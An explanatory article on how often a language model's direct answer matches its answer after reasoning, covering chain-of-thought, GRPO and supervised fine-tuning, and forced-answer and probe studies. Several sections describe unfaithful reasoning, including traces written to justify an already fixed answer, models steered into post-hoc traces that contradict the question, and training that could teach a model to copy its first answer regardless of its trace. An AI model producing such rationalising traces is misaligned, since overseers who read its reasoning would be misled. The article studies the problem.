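# Agreement between a language model's initial answer and its reasoned answer, and the reinforcement learning methods that reward it

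## How one model comes to give two answers

A large language model can answer a question immediately or write out some reasoning first. The two answers often differ, even though the same parameters produce both. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a similar question with only its answer, the model replied 27. When the prompt also included the worked solution to that similar question, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

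A model's initial answer is the one it gives before any reasoning, and its refined answer is the one it gives after reasoning or revision. The two agree when they are the same, whether or not they are correct. Some researchers now use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its responses, to make the two agree more often.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Write π for the model, q for the question and o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on for the tokens of the response. The probability of the whole response is then a product:

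π(o | q) = π(o₁ | q) × π(o₂ | q, o₁) × π(o₃ | q, o₁, o₂) × …

Each factor depends only on the text to the left of its token. An initial answer a therefore comes from π(a | q), which depends only on the question q. A refined answer comes from π(a | q, z), where z is the reasoning trace, the text the model writes between the question and the refined answer (many papers call it the chain of thought). In the apples example, the trace already contains the 3 by the time the model adds 6, so only one easy calculation remains. Without a trace, the model must do both calculations before it writes the first digit of its answer.

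An explanation written after an answer cannot improve that answer, because later text in a response cannot change earlier text. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of order on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The model solved 6.5% of the problems when it answered directly, 14.3% when it reasoned first, and 6.1% when it gave its reasoning after the answer. In another variant, the model wrote only a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed, and solved 6.4%. The gain therefore seems to come from the content of the intermediate steps and not from the extra tokens alone. These scores are low by today's standards, but the limit on what later text can do does not depend on them. Training can still improve the first answer in future responses, because it changes the model's parameters.

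A model is in direct mode when it answers without a reasoning trace. Many current models have a setting for this. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) used these settings to give five models 100 moral dilemmas, three times in each mode, and compared the majority verdicts. GPT-5.5 runs in direct mode when the user sets the reasoning effort to "none", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 does so when the user leaves out the parameter that turns thinking on. Gemini 3 Flash's lowest setting is "minimal", so the comparison for that model is between very little reasoning and somewhat more.

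Turning reasoning on changed the verdict in 9% of the dilemmas for Qwen3.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 6% for GPT-5.5, but only 1% for Claude and Gemini.

The models that reasoned longest also changed their verdicts most. Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639 reasoning tokens per call and DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 912, compared with 33 for Claude. The relationship is loose, since GPT-5.5 changed 6% of its verdicts with an average of 84 tokens, while Gemini changed 1% with an average of 532. Some of the changes may be noise, because a model sometimes gave different verdicts across samples in the same mode.

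On questions with a known answer, the gap can be far wider. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for text generation, cites scores for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on graduate-level science of 55.9 with thinking on and 41.7 with it off. The size of the gap depends heavily on the kind of question. *PaceReasoner* (Jia, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after training that rewarded it for matching the majority of its own answers. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the model scored 94.2% with reasoning and 8.1% without. On CSQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, it scored 84.0% with reasoning and 81.2% without. Word problems need several steps that build on each other, which most commonsense questions probably do not. Before that training, the model scored 28.5% on GSM8K when told to answer directly, but it wrote about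 200 tokens of reasoning anyway, so that figure does not measure its accuracy without reasoning.

The reasoned answer is sometimes worse than the initial one. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests character-level operations on text, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.952 without thinking and 0.886 with it when the prompt contained four examples. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 pairs of models on factual recall. Thinking raised accuracy in 18 pairs, and the average change across all 30 was a gain of 2.3 points. The largest loss was 11 points, which the paper attributes largely to the model refusing more questions.

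### From examples to rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example responses by raising their probability, token by token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives the quantity that SFT maximises:

J = average over the examples of (1/|o|) × Σₜ log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

Here |o| is the number of tokens in the example response. A token the model already gives probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, since log 1 = 0, while a token with probability 0.01 adds about −4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to increase the sum. Every token in an example gets the same weight, whether it is part of an answer or the reasoning around it, and nothing in the formula compares the model's initial answer with its refined one. This is partly why SFT often leaves the two answers in disagreement.

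Reinforcement learning doesn't need example responses for the model to copy. The model writes its own responses, and training makes the ones that score highly more likely. Training is on-policy if the current model has just produced the responses. A verifiable reward is a score that a rule computes, usually by checking the answer against a known solution. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives a score of 1 if the answer is equivalent to the known one and 0 otherwise. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs*, Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained models on multiple-choice questions about genome engineering, giving 2 points for the right option and 1 point for putting an explanation and an answer in their proper places. Neither rule checks whether the reasoning is sound.

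### GRPO, step by step

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses such scores to update the model. It is a variant of an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second model, typically of comparable size, to predict the reward. GRPO replaces that model's prediction with the average reward of several responses to the same question.

For each question, the model samples a group of G responses. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and Yin and colleagues used 4. Each response i then receives a reward rᵢ. In *DeepSeekMath* a trained reward model supplied the scores, but a rule works just as well in the formula. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the response's advantage:

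Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose a model samples four responses to the apples question, and only the first ends in 9. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean leaves 0.75 for the right response and −0.25 for each wrong one. The squared deviations average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Dividing by it gives advantages of about 1.73 for the right response and −0.58 for each wrong one. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squares by three instead of four changes the advantages to 1.5 and −0.5.

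With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage depends only on the share p of correct responses in the group. A right response gets √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)). One success in sixteen attempts would earn an advantage of about 3.87, so rare successes count for more. If all the responses are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then teaches the model nothing about the question. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, or set a floor under it, to avoid dividing by zero.)

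The update raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in responses with a negative one. For each token, GRPO takes the ratio ρ between the probability that the model gives the token now and the probability it gave when it sampled the response. It then maximises the average over tokens of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − β × D

The clip keeps a single batch of responses from moving the model too far. If ε = 0.2 and a token in the right response had probability 0.30, raising its probability past 0.36 no longer increases the first term. In a wrong response, lowering the same token's probability below 0.24 doesn't increase the first term either. The clip matters only when the model is updated several times on one batch. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, so ρ is 1 and the gradient is much like that of SFT on the model's own responses,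 weighted by the advantage instead of a constant 1.

The term β × D penalises drift from a reference model, usually the model after SFT. D estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, while *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty to let the model explore more. The original formula averages within each response first, so a token in a 1,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response. *PrAg-PO* (2026) instead averages over all the tokens in the group at once, which it describes as widely adopted in reinforcement learning libraries.

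When the reward comes only at the end of a response, all the response's tokens share one advantage, including those of the first answer. For example, a response might open with 27, reason, and close with 9, under a rule that checks only the closing answer. If its advantage is 1.73, the update makes both the closing 9 and the opening 27 more likely. Over many groups, these effects on the opening answer tend to cancel, because a response that opens and closes with 9 earns the same reward. But the rule does not directly reward opening with the right answer. A developer who wants a better first answer, or one that matches the second, has to include that in the reward.

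### Why anyone wants the two answers to agree

The most obvious reason to improve a model's initial answer is to save time. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had models predict how individual people would respond to survey questions. Thinking mode took 21 times as long per prediction for Qwen 3, 5 times for Gemma 4 and 3 times for Ministral 3, and accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points. Extra tokens help more on harder tasks. *Exstill* cites a rise from 67.1% to 76.3% on eight reasoning benchmarks when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash runs at a higher effort setting, with roughly 2.5 times the output. If the initial answer could be made as accurate as the reasoned one, the user would get that accuracy without the wait.

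A good first answer can also be used before the reasoning is finished. In *VideoAuto-R1*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer a question about a video, reason, and then answer again. The software stops after the first answer if the model gave it a high enough probability. On VideoMME, a general test of video understanding, the first and second answers both scored 67.3%, though they could have been wrong on different questions. On VideoMMMU, which demands more reasoning, the first answers scored 54.6% and the second 58.7%. With early stopping, responses averaged 44 tokens, compared with 149 for a model that Liu and colleagues trained to reason every time.

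The remaining motive is trust, because readers want a reasoning trace to be an account of how the model reached its decision. Wei and colleagues described the trace as "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, while conceding that nobody could yet fully characterise the computations behind an answer. Agreement alone cannot establish that a trace is such an account, since a model that gives the same answer with and without one may have reasoned its way back to a sound first answer or written a justification for an answer that was already fixed. Reasoning-answer consistency, meaning that the trace supports the answer that follows it, is a separate property, and a reward for correct answers does not guarantee it. Yin and colleagues examined ten questions that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. In some cases the reasoning had improved along with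 the answer, but in others it was still flawed or simply asserted that the chosen option was the best one.

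## What it means for the two answers to agree

Researchers compare the reasoned answer with different kinds of early answer, which they often call "initial" or "first". A model may write nothing before one kind and thousands of tokens before another, so an agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind was used.

| Early answer | What the model has written before it | How researchers obtain it |
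|---|---|---|
| Opening answer | Nothing | They read it at the start of the response |
| Direct-mode answer | Nothing | They run the model separately, without reasoning |
| First candidate answer | Part of a reasoning trace | They search the trace for the first possible answer |
| First attempt | Possibly a whole reasoning trace | They read the response that came before a request to revise |

An opening answer appears in the same response as the refined one, as in the video model that Liu and colleagues trained to answer, reason and answer again. The model generates its reasoning from text that already includes the opening answer, so the opening answer can influence the refined one.

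A direct-mode answer comes from a separate run, so it cannot have that influence. Researchers get one by turning reasoning off or by direct prompting, which means telling the model to reply with only the answer. The two runs then have different prompts or settings, which may cause part of any difference between the answers.

A first candidate answer is the first possible answer in a reasoning trace. On the apples question, a trace might reach 9, recheck the arithmetic, and then give 9 as the final answer. The model had done all the necessary reasoning before it wrote the first 9.

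A first attempt is a complete response that a user or program then asks the model to check or improve. It may already include a long reasoning trace. The model may change its answer simply because the user's wording suggests that it is wrong.

Only the opening answer and the direct-mode answer are initial answers in the strict sense, because no reasoning comes before them.

Researchers can look for an answer before the model writes it in two other ways. They can cut a trace off partway and force the model to answer at once. If they remove the whole trace, the forced answer is close to a direct-mode answer, and later cuts show how the answer changes as the model reasons. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. A probe used before the trace begins predicts the refined answer, but this prediction is not itself an answer from the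 model.

### Agreement, consistency and majority voting

Agreement and reasoning-answer consistency can each hold without the other. Suppose a model first answers 27 to the apples question, then works out in its trace that 3 + 6 = 9. If its refined answer is still 27, the two answers agree, but the trace doesn't support the refined one. If its refined answer is 9, it follows from the trace but disagrees with the initial answer.

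A trace can also support its answer and still be false. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) altered the internal activations of several models to push them towards wrong answers. One question stated that Mel had finished above Ada in a golf tournament. The altered model wrote that Ada had therefore finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada came first. The conclusion follows from the trace, but the trace contradicts the question. In another case, a model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. Some training methods score the trace to discourage such failures, but this aim is separate from making the two answers agree.

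Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, compares a model's reasoned answers with one another. The model reasons through the same question many times, and the software returns the most common answer. A large majority doesn't show what the model would answer without reasoning. For example, a model could answer 9 in 60 of 64 reasoned responses, but 27 every time it responds without reasoning.

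*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the answer at the end of a reasoning trace with the one the model reaches when it reasons again from the first three quarters of the trace's tokens. Right answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, a maths competition, right answers recurred 95.5% of the time and wrong ones 61.7%. The gap was much smaller for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 on olympiad science questions, at 45.0% and 37.5%. An answer that recurs is therefore more likely to be right than one that changes, but wrong answers often recur too.

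### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions twice, once in direct mode and once with reasoning. The results are invented:

| Result | Questions | Questions with the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 57 | 57 |
| Only the initial answer right | 3 | 0 |
| Only the refined answer right | 28 | 0 |
| Both answers wrong | 12 | 5 |

The two answers agree on 57 + 5 = 62 questions, so the agreement rate is 62%. The initial answer is right on 57 + 3 = 60 questions and the refined answer on 57 + 28 = 85. Reasoning corrected 28 wrong answers and made 3 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 25 percentage points in accuracy. On another 7 questions, it replaced one wrong answer with another.

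Suppose a developer trains the model until its two answers always agree. The model could learn to repeat its initial answer after reasoning, whatever the trace contains. It could also learn to give the reasoned answer immediately.

| Model | Agreement | Initial accuracy | Refined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62% | 60% | 85% |
| After learning to copy the initial answer | 100% | 60% | 60% |
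| After learning to give the refined answer early | 100% | 85% | 85% |

Refined accuracy falls by 25 points if the model just repeats its initial answer after reasoning, while initial accuracy rises by 25 points if the model learns to give the refined answer from the start. The agreement rate is 100% in both cases, so researchers have to report both accuracies along with it.

The two accuracies limit the agreement rate, but they can't replace it. If the accuracies on 100 questions are 60% and 85%, both answers must be right on at least 45 questions, because 60 + 85 exceeds 100 by 45. Agreement is therefore at least 45%. It is at most 75%, because only one answer is right on at least 25 questions. In general, the agreement rate can't exceed 100% minus the gap between the accuracies. For example, the Qwen3 model that Jia and colleagues trained was 86.1 points less accurate on GSM8K without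 reasoning, so its two answers could have agreed on at most 13.9% of the problems.

Before training, agreement also helps a user judge which answers to trust. In the example, the refined answer is right on 57 of the 62 questions where the two answers agree (92%), and on 28 of the 38 where they differ (74%). If a model just copies its initial answer, agreement no longer helps the user, because the two answers agree on every question, including the 40 it gets wrong.

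Chance can also raise or lower the agreement rate. Two random guesses at a yes-or-no question agree half the time, and a model can give different answers in two runs of the same mode, as Madur found with moral dilemmas. Running each mode more than once shows how much disagreement comes from sampling alone.

### Cutting the trace and forcing an answer

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used forced answers to track a model's answer through its reasoning. They split each trace into sentences and, after each one, added the marker that ends the model's reasoning, followed by the first few characters of an answer. On multiple-choice questions, the next token then had to be the letter of an option, and they recorded the most probable letter.

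A trace of n sentences gives n + 1 forced answers, A₀ to Aₙ, where A₀ comes before any reasoning. For example, a trace of eight sentences might give the answers C, C, B, C, C, D, D, D, D. The answer switches three times. The move to B is a temporary flip, which Datta and colleagues define as a departure of no more than three sentences before the model returns to its earlier answer. They also smoothed the sequences by accepting a new answer only after it had lasted for several sentences. Smoothing removes the flip to B and leaves one switch, from C to D. The answer settles on D after the fifth sentence, and the last three sentences don't change it.

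Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, checked whether forced answers are a valid measure. Forced answers from complete traces matched the model's own final answer in 98.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and test. Replacing an unfinished trace with one from a different question lowered accuracy by 17.8 points for Qwen3-14B and 18.1 points for gpt-oss-20b. The forced answer therefore depends on the trace's content, not just its length.

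The early answer also depends on the prompt. Carlon and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and produce a usable answer early, then stopped it after 512 tokens. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, was 63.5%, compared with 59.7% under the ordinary prompt. Part of the gain came from traces that had finished before the cutoff, but accuracy was also 2.7 points higher among pairs in which neither trace had finished.

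Carlon and colleagues write that a forced answer shows "which answer is available, not when the model decided". A model that would answer D if stopped might still go on to consider C. The title of Datta and colleagues' study is therefore stronger than their method supports, although the method does show when further reasoning stopped changing the forced answer.

### How early answers settle

The result depends heavily on the task. Datta and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 maths problems with one-token answers, 1,000 questions that required writing a search query, and 1,000 requests that required choosing a tool. They counted two search queries as the same if a separate model rated them similar enough.

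| Task | Same forced answer throughout | Same after smoothing | Temporary flips per trace | Reasoning tokens after the last lasting switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 98.8% | 0.14 | 56.6% |
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% | 2.02 | 43.1% |
| Search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 0.26 | 44.7% |
| Maths | 19.4% | 23.5% | 3.40 | 51.8% |

Datta and colleagues report that, overall, the answer changed on only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The 32% figure is low in large part because the answer almost never changed in tool choice. In maths, it changed on about three quarters of the problems, even after smoothing, and on about 85% for GPT-OSS-20B at high effort.

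The share of questions whose forced answer never changed is also a lower bound on agreement, because the initial and refined answers still agree if the answer moves from C to B and back to C. The agreement rate for multiple choice was therefore at least 58.6%, and probably higher.

Accuracy varied with the task in a similar way. Removing all the reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 14.6 points on multiple-choice questions and 60.3 points on maths problems. With Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro, Carlon and colleagues found that accuracy rose gradually, from 50.4% with no reasoning to 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. If a trace finished before the limit, they used the model's own answer. These figures are averages over many questions, so the answer to any one question may still have changed suddenly.

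Nobody can tell that a switch was the last until the trace has ended, even if the tokens after it seem wasted. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict during the trace whether the current answer would match the final one, and stopped the model when the probe was confident enough. On the maths problems, stopping early enough to save 502 tokens per problem lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. The model wrote more than 1,000 tokens on average after the last switch that lasted, but saving 1,048 tokens lowered accuracy by 19.2 points, so the probe evidently couldn't find the right place to stop on every problem.

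An answer that stays the same isn't necessarily right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions, Datta and colleagues report an accuracy of 5.2%, but the forced answer stayed the same throughout on 39.2% of the questions. At least 34% of the questions therefore had the same wrong answer from start to finish. On problems from AIME 2026, a maths competition, accuracy was 72.7% and the answer stayed the same on only 27.2%, so many of the correct answers came after the model had changed its answer.

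### After the first candidate answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what happens after a model reaches its first candidate answer. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They then used another language model to mark every line that gave a possible answer. People who checked 426 of these extracted answers accepted about 94%.

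Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged or kept a correct answer correct. Usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a correct one.

Counting reflections makes correction look rarer than it is. If a trace reaches a wrong answer, corrects it, and then restates the right answer five times, only one of its six reflections is a correction. Comparing the accuracy of first candidates and final answers avoids this problem. Final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate on average over the five sets, and 3.4 to 8.6 points more accurate on Olympiad Bench, a set of competition problems. Errors in extracting the candidates could account for part of these differences, which are about as large as the extraction error rate.

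In a more direct test, Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the model used 29.9% fewer tokens. The reasoning after the first candidate therefore added some accuracy, but much less than the reasoning before it.

Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 7,918 tokens of reasoning before its first candidate answer and 3,305 after it. The first candidate can therefore agree with the final answer often even if the direct-mode answer very rarely does.

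The same distinction matters for reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues compared MiroMind-M1-RL-7B, a maths model, with the SFT model that its reinforcement learning started from. The accuracy of the first candidate rose by 7.7 points, while the gain from later reflections grew by only 0.1 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Reinforcement learning mostly improved the reasoning that leads to the first candidate and barely changed the models' ability to correct themselves afterwards. Only a direct-mode test could show whether it also improved their answers without reasoning.

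SFT had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues built six training sets of 28 million tokens each by cutting traces at the first through sixth candidate answers. Averaged over two models, training on the longest traces gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on the shortest, and 3.75 of those points came from better first candidates. Training on examples of successful correction did not help models correct themselves. Llama 3.1 8B turned a wrong candidate into a right one about 5% of the time, whether all or none of its training traces contained such a correction.

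### Removing the trace or replacing it with a wrong one

A forced answer shows whether the model can reach the same answer without its trace, but not whether a different trace would have changed that answer. Cox and colleagues tested both in five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using yes-or-no questions such as whether it is an anachronism for a man to speak into his iPhone during the battle of Iwo Jima.

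For each model and task, they took 50 responses in which the model had answered correctly. In the removal test, they replaced the trace with an ellipsis and had the model answer immediately. In the wrong-trace test, GPT-5 made small edits to the trace so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The ranges below cover the five models:

| Task | Answers changed after removal | Answers changed by a wrong trace |
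|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social norms | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 10–52% | 16–54% |

In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, removal changed at most 20% of the answers. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on sports, at 52%.

In the anachronism tests, the models rarely needed a trace to answer the questions, but they usually followed a misleading trace when they had one. They could answer early, but their answers could still change. Agreement between the initial and reasoned answers is therefore not enough to establish early commitment, which means that the rest of the trace no longer changes the answer. The harm from early commitment, if any, depends on whether the early answer was right.

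The removal test can give a different result from direct prompting. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 83.2% on logical deduction with reasoning, and removing the trace changed none of the 50 right answers sampled. That suggests an accuracy of roughly 83% or more without a trace, but the model scored only 72.4% under direct prompting. One likely reason is that the removal test's prompt still contained worked examples with reasoning, while the direct prompt contained the same examples with only their answers. Chance may also have contributed, since the sample was only 50 answers.

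Cox and colleagues then looked for the refined answer inside the models before any reasoning began. They averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and questions it went on to answer "no", and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. They scored the probe by the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored at least 0.988 on anachronisms and social norms, but between 0.688 and 0.878 on logical deduction, where reasoning tends to help more.

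A probe can predict a model's answer well even if the model hasn't chosen it yet, because the probe may detect a feature of the question that usually goes with one answer, such as a modern device in a wartime scene. To test whether the probe's direction has a causal role, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations while the model was writing. This changed answers more often than an equally large addition in an unrelated direction. But they added it throughout the response, including the final answer, so it may have acted partly on the choice of the last few words.

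The evidence is weaker for models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Cox and colleagues repeated the experiments on one such model, GPT-OSS-20B. The probe worked well only on anachronisms, and adding its direction to the activations had a negligible effect on the answers. They suggest that such models work out their answers largely within the trace.

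## Why supervised fine-tuning often leaves the two answers apart

Developers often run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning when they teach a model to reason. They could write examples that contain an initial answer, some reasoning and a refined answer, to teach the model to make the two answers agree. This may not work, for four reasons. SFT never compares the model's own two answers. The examples can teach the model to copy its first answer, or to get that answer wrong. They don't contain the model's own mistakes. And some questions take more steps than an immediate answer allows. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and SFT has worked well in some experiments.

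### What SFT measures

Take an example response made of an initial answer a, a reasoning trace z and a refined answer b. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging SFT and RL*, write the SFT loss, the quantity that training reduces, as the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole response. Grouping the tokens into the three parts of this example gives:

π(a, z, b | q) = π(a | q) × π(z | q, a) × π(b | q, a, z)

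loss = −log π(a | q) − log π(z | q, a) − log π(b | q, a, z)

The grouping follows from the standard formula, but Zhu and colleagues do not report it. Each term measures how well the model predicts one part of the example. Suppose the example opens with 9, works through the apples question and closes with 9. If the model gives the opening 9 a probability of 0.2 and the closing 9 a probability of 0.95, those two terms are 1.61 and 0.05. Training can lower the sum by raising either probability. No term depends on whether the model would open with 27 and close with 9 when generating its own response.

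Supervised fine-tuning can produce agreement even though it doesn't compare the two answers. If a model reproduced its training examples perfectly, its two answers would match exactly as often as those in the examples. But the opening answer is harder to learn, because the model has to solve the question immediately, whereas it can usually read the closing answer off the reasoning trace. On new questions, the closing answer is therefore likely to be right more often.

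The trace also accounts for most of the loss. If it has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.3 each, it contributes 300 to the total, while the opening answer in the example above contributes 1.61. Most of each update will probably go towards predicting the trace.

Many training examples of reasoning have no initial answer. The loss then has no term for π(a | q), so any change in the model's direct-mode answers is a side effect. Likewise, if the examples contain only answers, any change in the model's reasoned answers is a side effect. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, trained four models to judge whether an image is persuasive for a given message, such as "Make coffee at home". After training on the labels alone, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on persuasive and unpersuasive images) was 5.5 to 9.4 points lower when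 they were told to reason first than when they answered directly.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasoning first lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points before training but by 5.5 points afterwards, because SFT improved direct answers more than reasoned ones. Some of the loss in other models came from their failure to follow the instruction to reason. LLaVA-1.6-7B, for example, didn't write the requested reasoning in 86.4% of cases. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy, not agreement, so their result shows that the accuracy gap between the two modes widened, but not how often the answers differed.

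### Copying the first answer, or learning a wrong one

Suppose that in every example the refined answer repeats the initial one. The model can then predict the refined answer perfectly, bringing the last term of the loss to zero, in at least two ways. It can copy its initial answer or take the answer that the trace reaches. These rules give different results only when the trace reaches a different answer from the initial one, which never happens in the examples.

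The data therefore don't favour the rule that allows correction. Copying the opening answer is probably easier to learn, because the model doesn't need to understand the trace. If the trace ends by stating its answer, though, the model can just as easily copy that. The middle term adds to the problem by teaching the model to write traces that lead to the opening answer, as they do in every example. If the model opens with 27 on a new question, it may then write a trace to justify 27. This argument is also a derivation, and how strongly a real model copies will depend on its earlier training.

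A developer could instead use examples that start with a wrong answer and then correct it. The first term of the loss would then train the model to give wrong first answers. If 30% of the examples start with a wrong answer, a model that fits them perfectly will also do so 30% of the time, even on questions it could have answered correctly at once. The developer can avoid this by leaving the first answer out of the loss, so that the model learns only how to continue after a mistake. But then SFT no longer improves the model's first answer, which was half the purpose.

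Examples that always correct the initial answer also teach the model the shortcut of changing its answer every time. In the earlier illustration with 100 questions, 60 initial answers were right. A model that always changed its answer would get all 60 wrong on the second try. The examples therefore need to include both answers to keep and answers to change, and the model has to learn to tell them apart.

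The best-known test of this problem is in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues had models attempt a problem and then revise the attempt without being told whether it was right. The first attempt already included reasoning, so it was not strictly an initial answer. After SFT on pairs of attempts in which the second was correct, the models made few changes to their first attempts, and their second attempts at maths problems were only slightly more accurate.

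Their own method, SCoRe, used reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage trained the model to give better second attempts while a penalty kept its first attempts close to those of the original model. The second stage rewarded both attempts and added a bonus when the second attempt improved on the first. After training, second attempts were about four points more accurate than first attempts on maths problems. Kang and colleagues found in 2025 that adding examples of successful correction to the training data did not make models better at correcting themselves, which is consistent with the weak result for SFT.

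### Somebody else's mistakes

During SFT, the model learns to predict each token from the example's earlier tokens, but in use it predicts from tokens it generated itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The last term of the loss trains the model to produce the refined answer after the example's initial answer and trace, but in use it must produce the refined answer after its own.

Small differences add up over a long trace. If a model has an independent 1% chance at each step of writing something unlike its examples, about 63% of its 100-step traces will contain at least one such step. SFT has given the model little practice in recovering from such steps.

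In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, SFT made a model better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts collected from it before training. It did not improve the model's corrections of its new first attempts as much. Training had changed the mistakes the model made, so the earlier attempts were no longer representative.

Zhu and colleagues argue that a student trained on a fixed dataset tends to overfit the habits of the teacher, the model that wrote the examples. In their analysis, a teacher's trace differs from an ideal one by an error that all teachers share plus an error particular to that teacher. If the particular errors are independent, averaging over m teachers divides their expected squared size by m but doesn't reduce the shared error.

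The analysis simplifies by treating traces as points that can be averaged, although the training method picks one teacher's trace at random for each difficult question. More teachers may well give a student a wider range of approaches, but their traces still can't teach it to recover from its own errors unless it happens to make the same errors as the teachers.

### SFT compared with training on the model's own responses

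Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Masked Self-Distillation*. They wanted a model to give the answers it would reach by reasoning while writing less of the reasoning, or none. They used two copies of the same model. The teacher ran with thinking on and its parameters fixed, while the student ran with thinking off and learned from the teacher.

For each question, the teacher first wrote a full response, and Kalwar and colleagues kept only the questions it solved. They then gave the teacher the question and some fraction of its own trace, while the student got only the question. The student wrote a response. At each token of that response, they compared the student's probabilities with the teacher's and trained the student to reduce the difference, measured as

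D = Σᵥ s(v) × log( s(v) / t(v) )

where s(v) and t(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the next token v. This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence weighted by the student's probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the student gives them 0.8 and 0.2 and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9, D is about 1.36. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. The penalty is large when the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely.

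When the teacher sees its whole trace, this loss compares the student's probabilities without a trace to the original model's probabilities with one. SFT lacks this comparison. The training is also on-policy, since the student writes the responses.

For the SFT version, Kalwar and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's own text with the same part of the trace left out. When they left out the whole trace, the student learned to go directly from the question to the teacher's correct solution.

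The training task was graph colouring. The model gets a list of ten points and the connections between them, and has to give each point a colour so that no two connected points match. The training graphs had 18 connections and needed three or four colours. The harder test graphs had 30 connections and needed six colours, and Kalwar and colleagues generated them in two ways: by choosing connections at random, or by favouring points that already had many. They also tested the models on the maths problems in GSM8K, which were not part of this training. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-4B:

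| Training | Familiar graphs | Harder random graphs | Harder graphs with hubs | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, thinking off | 29.2% | 13.7% | 18.4% | 86.1% |
| None, thinking on | 91.9% | 45.4% | 62.1% | 94.2% |
| SFT, whole trace left out | 88.7% | 11.4% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| On-policy, whole trace left out | 11.5% | 10.5% | 10.6% | 87.0% |
| SFT, first 70% left out | 94.2% | 52.7% | 72.1% | 68.5% |
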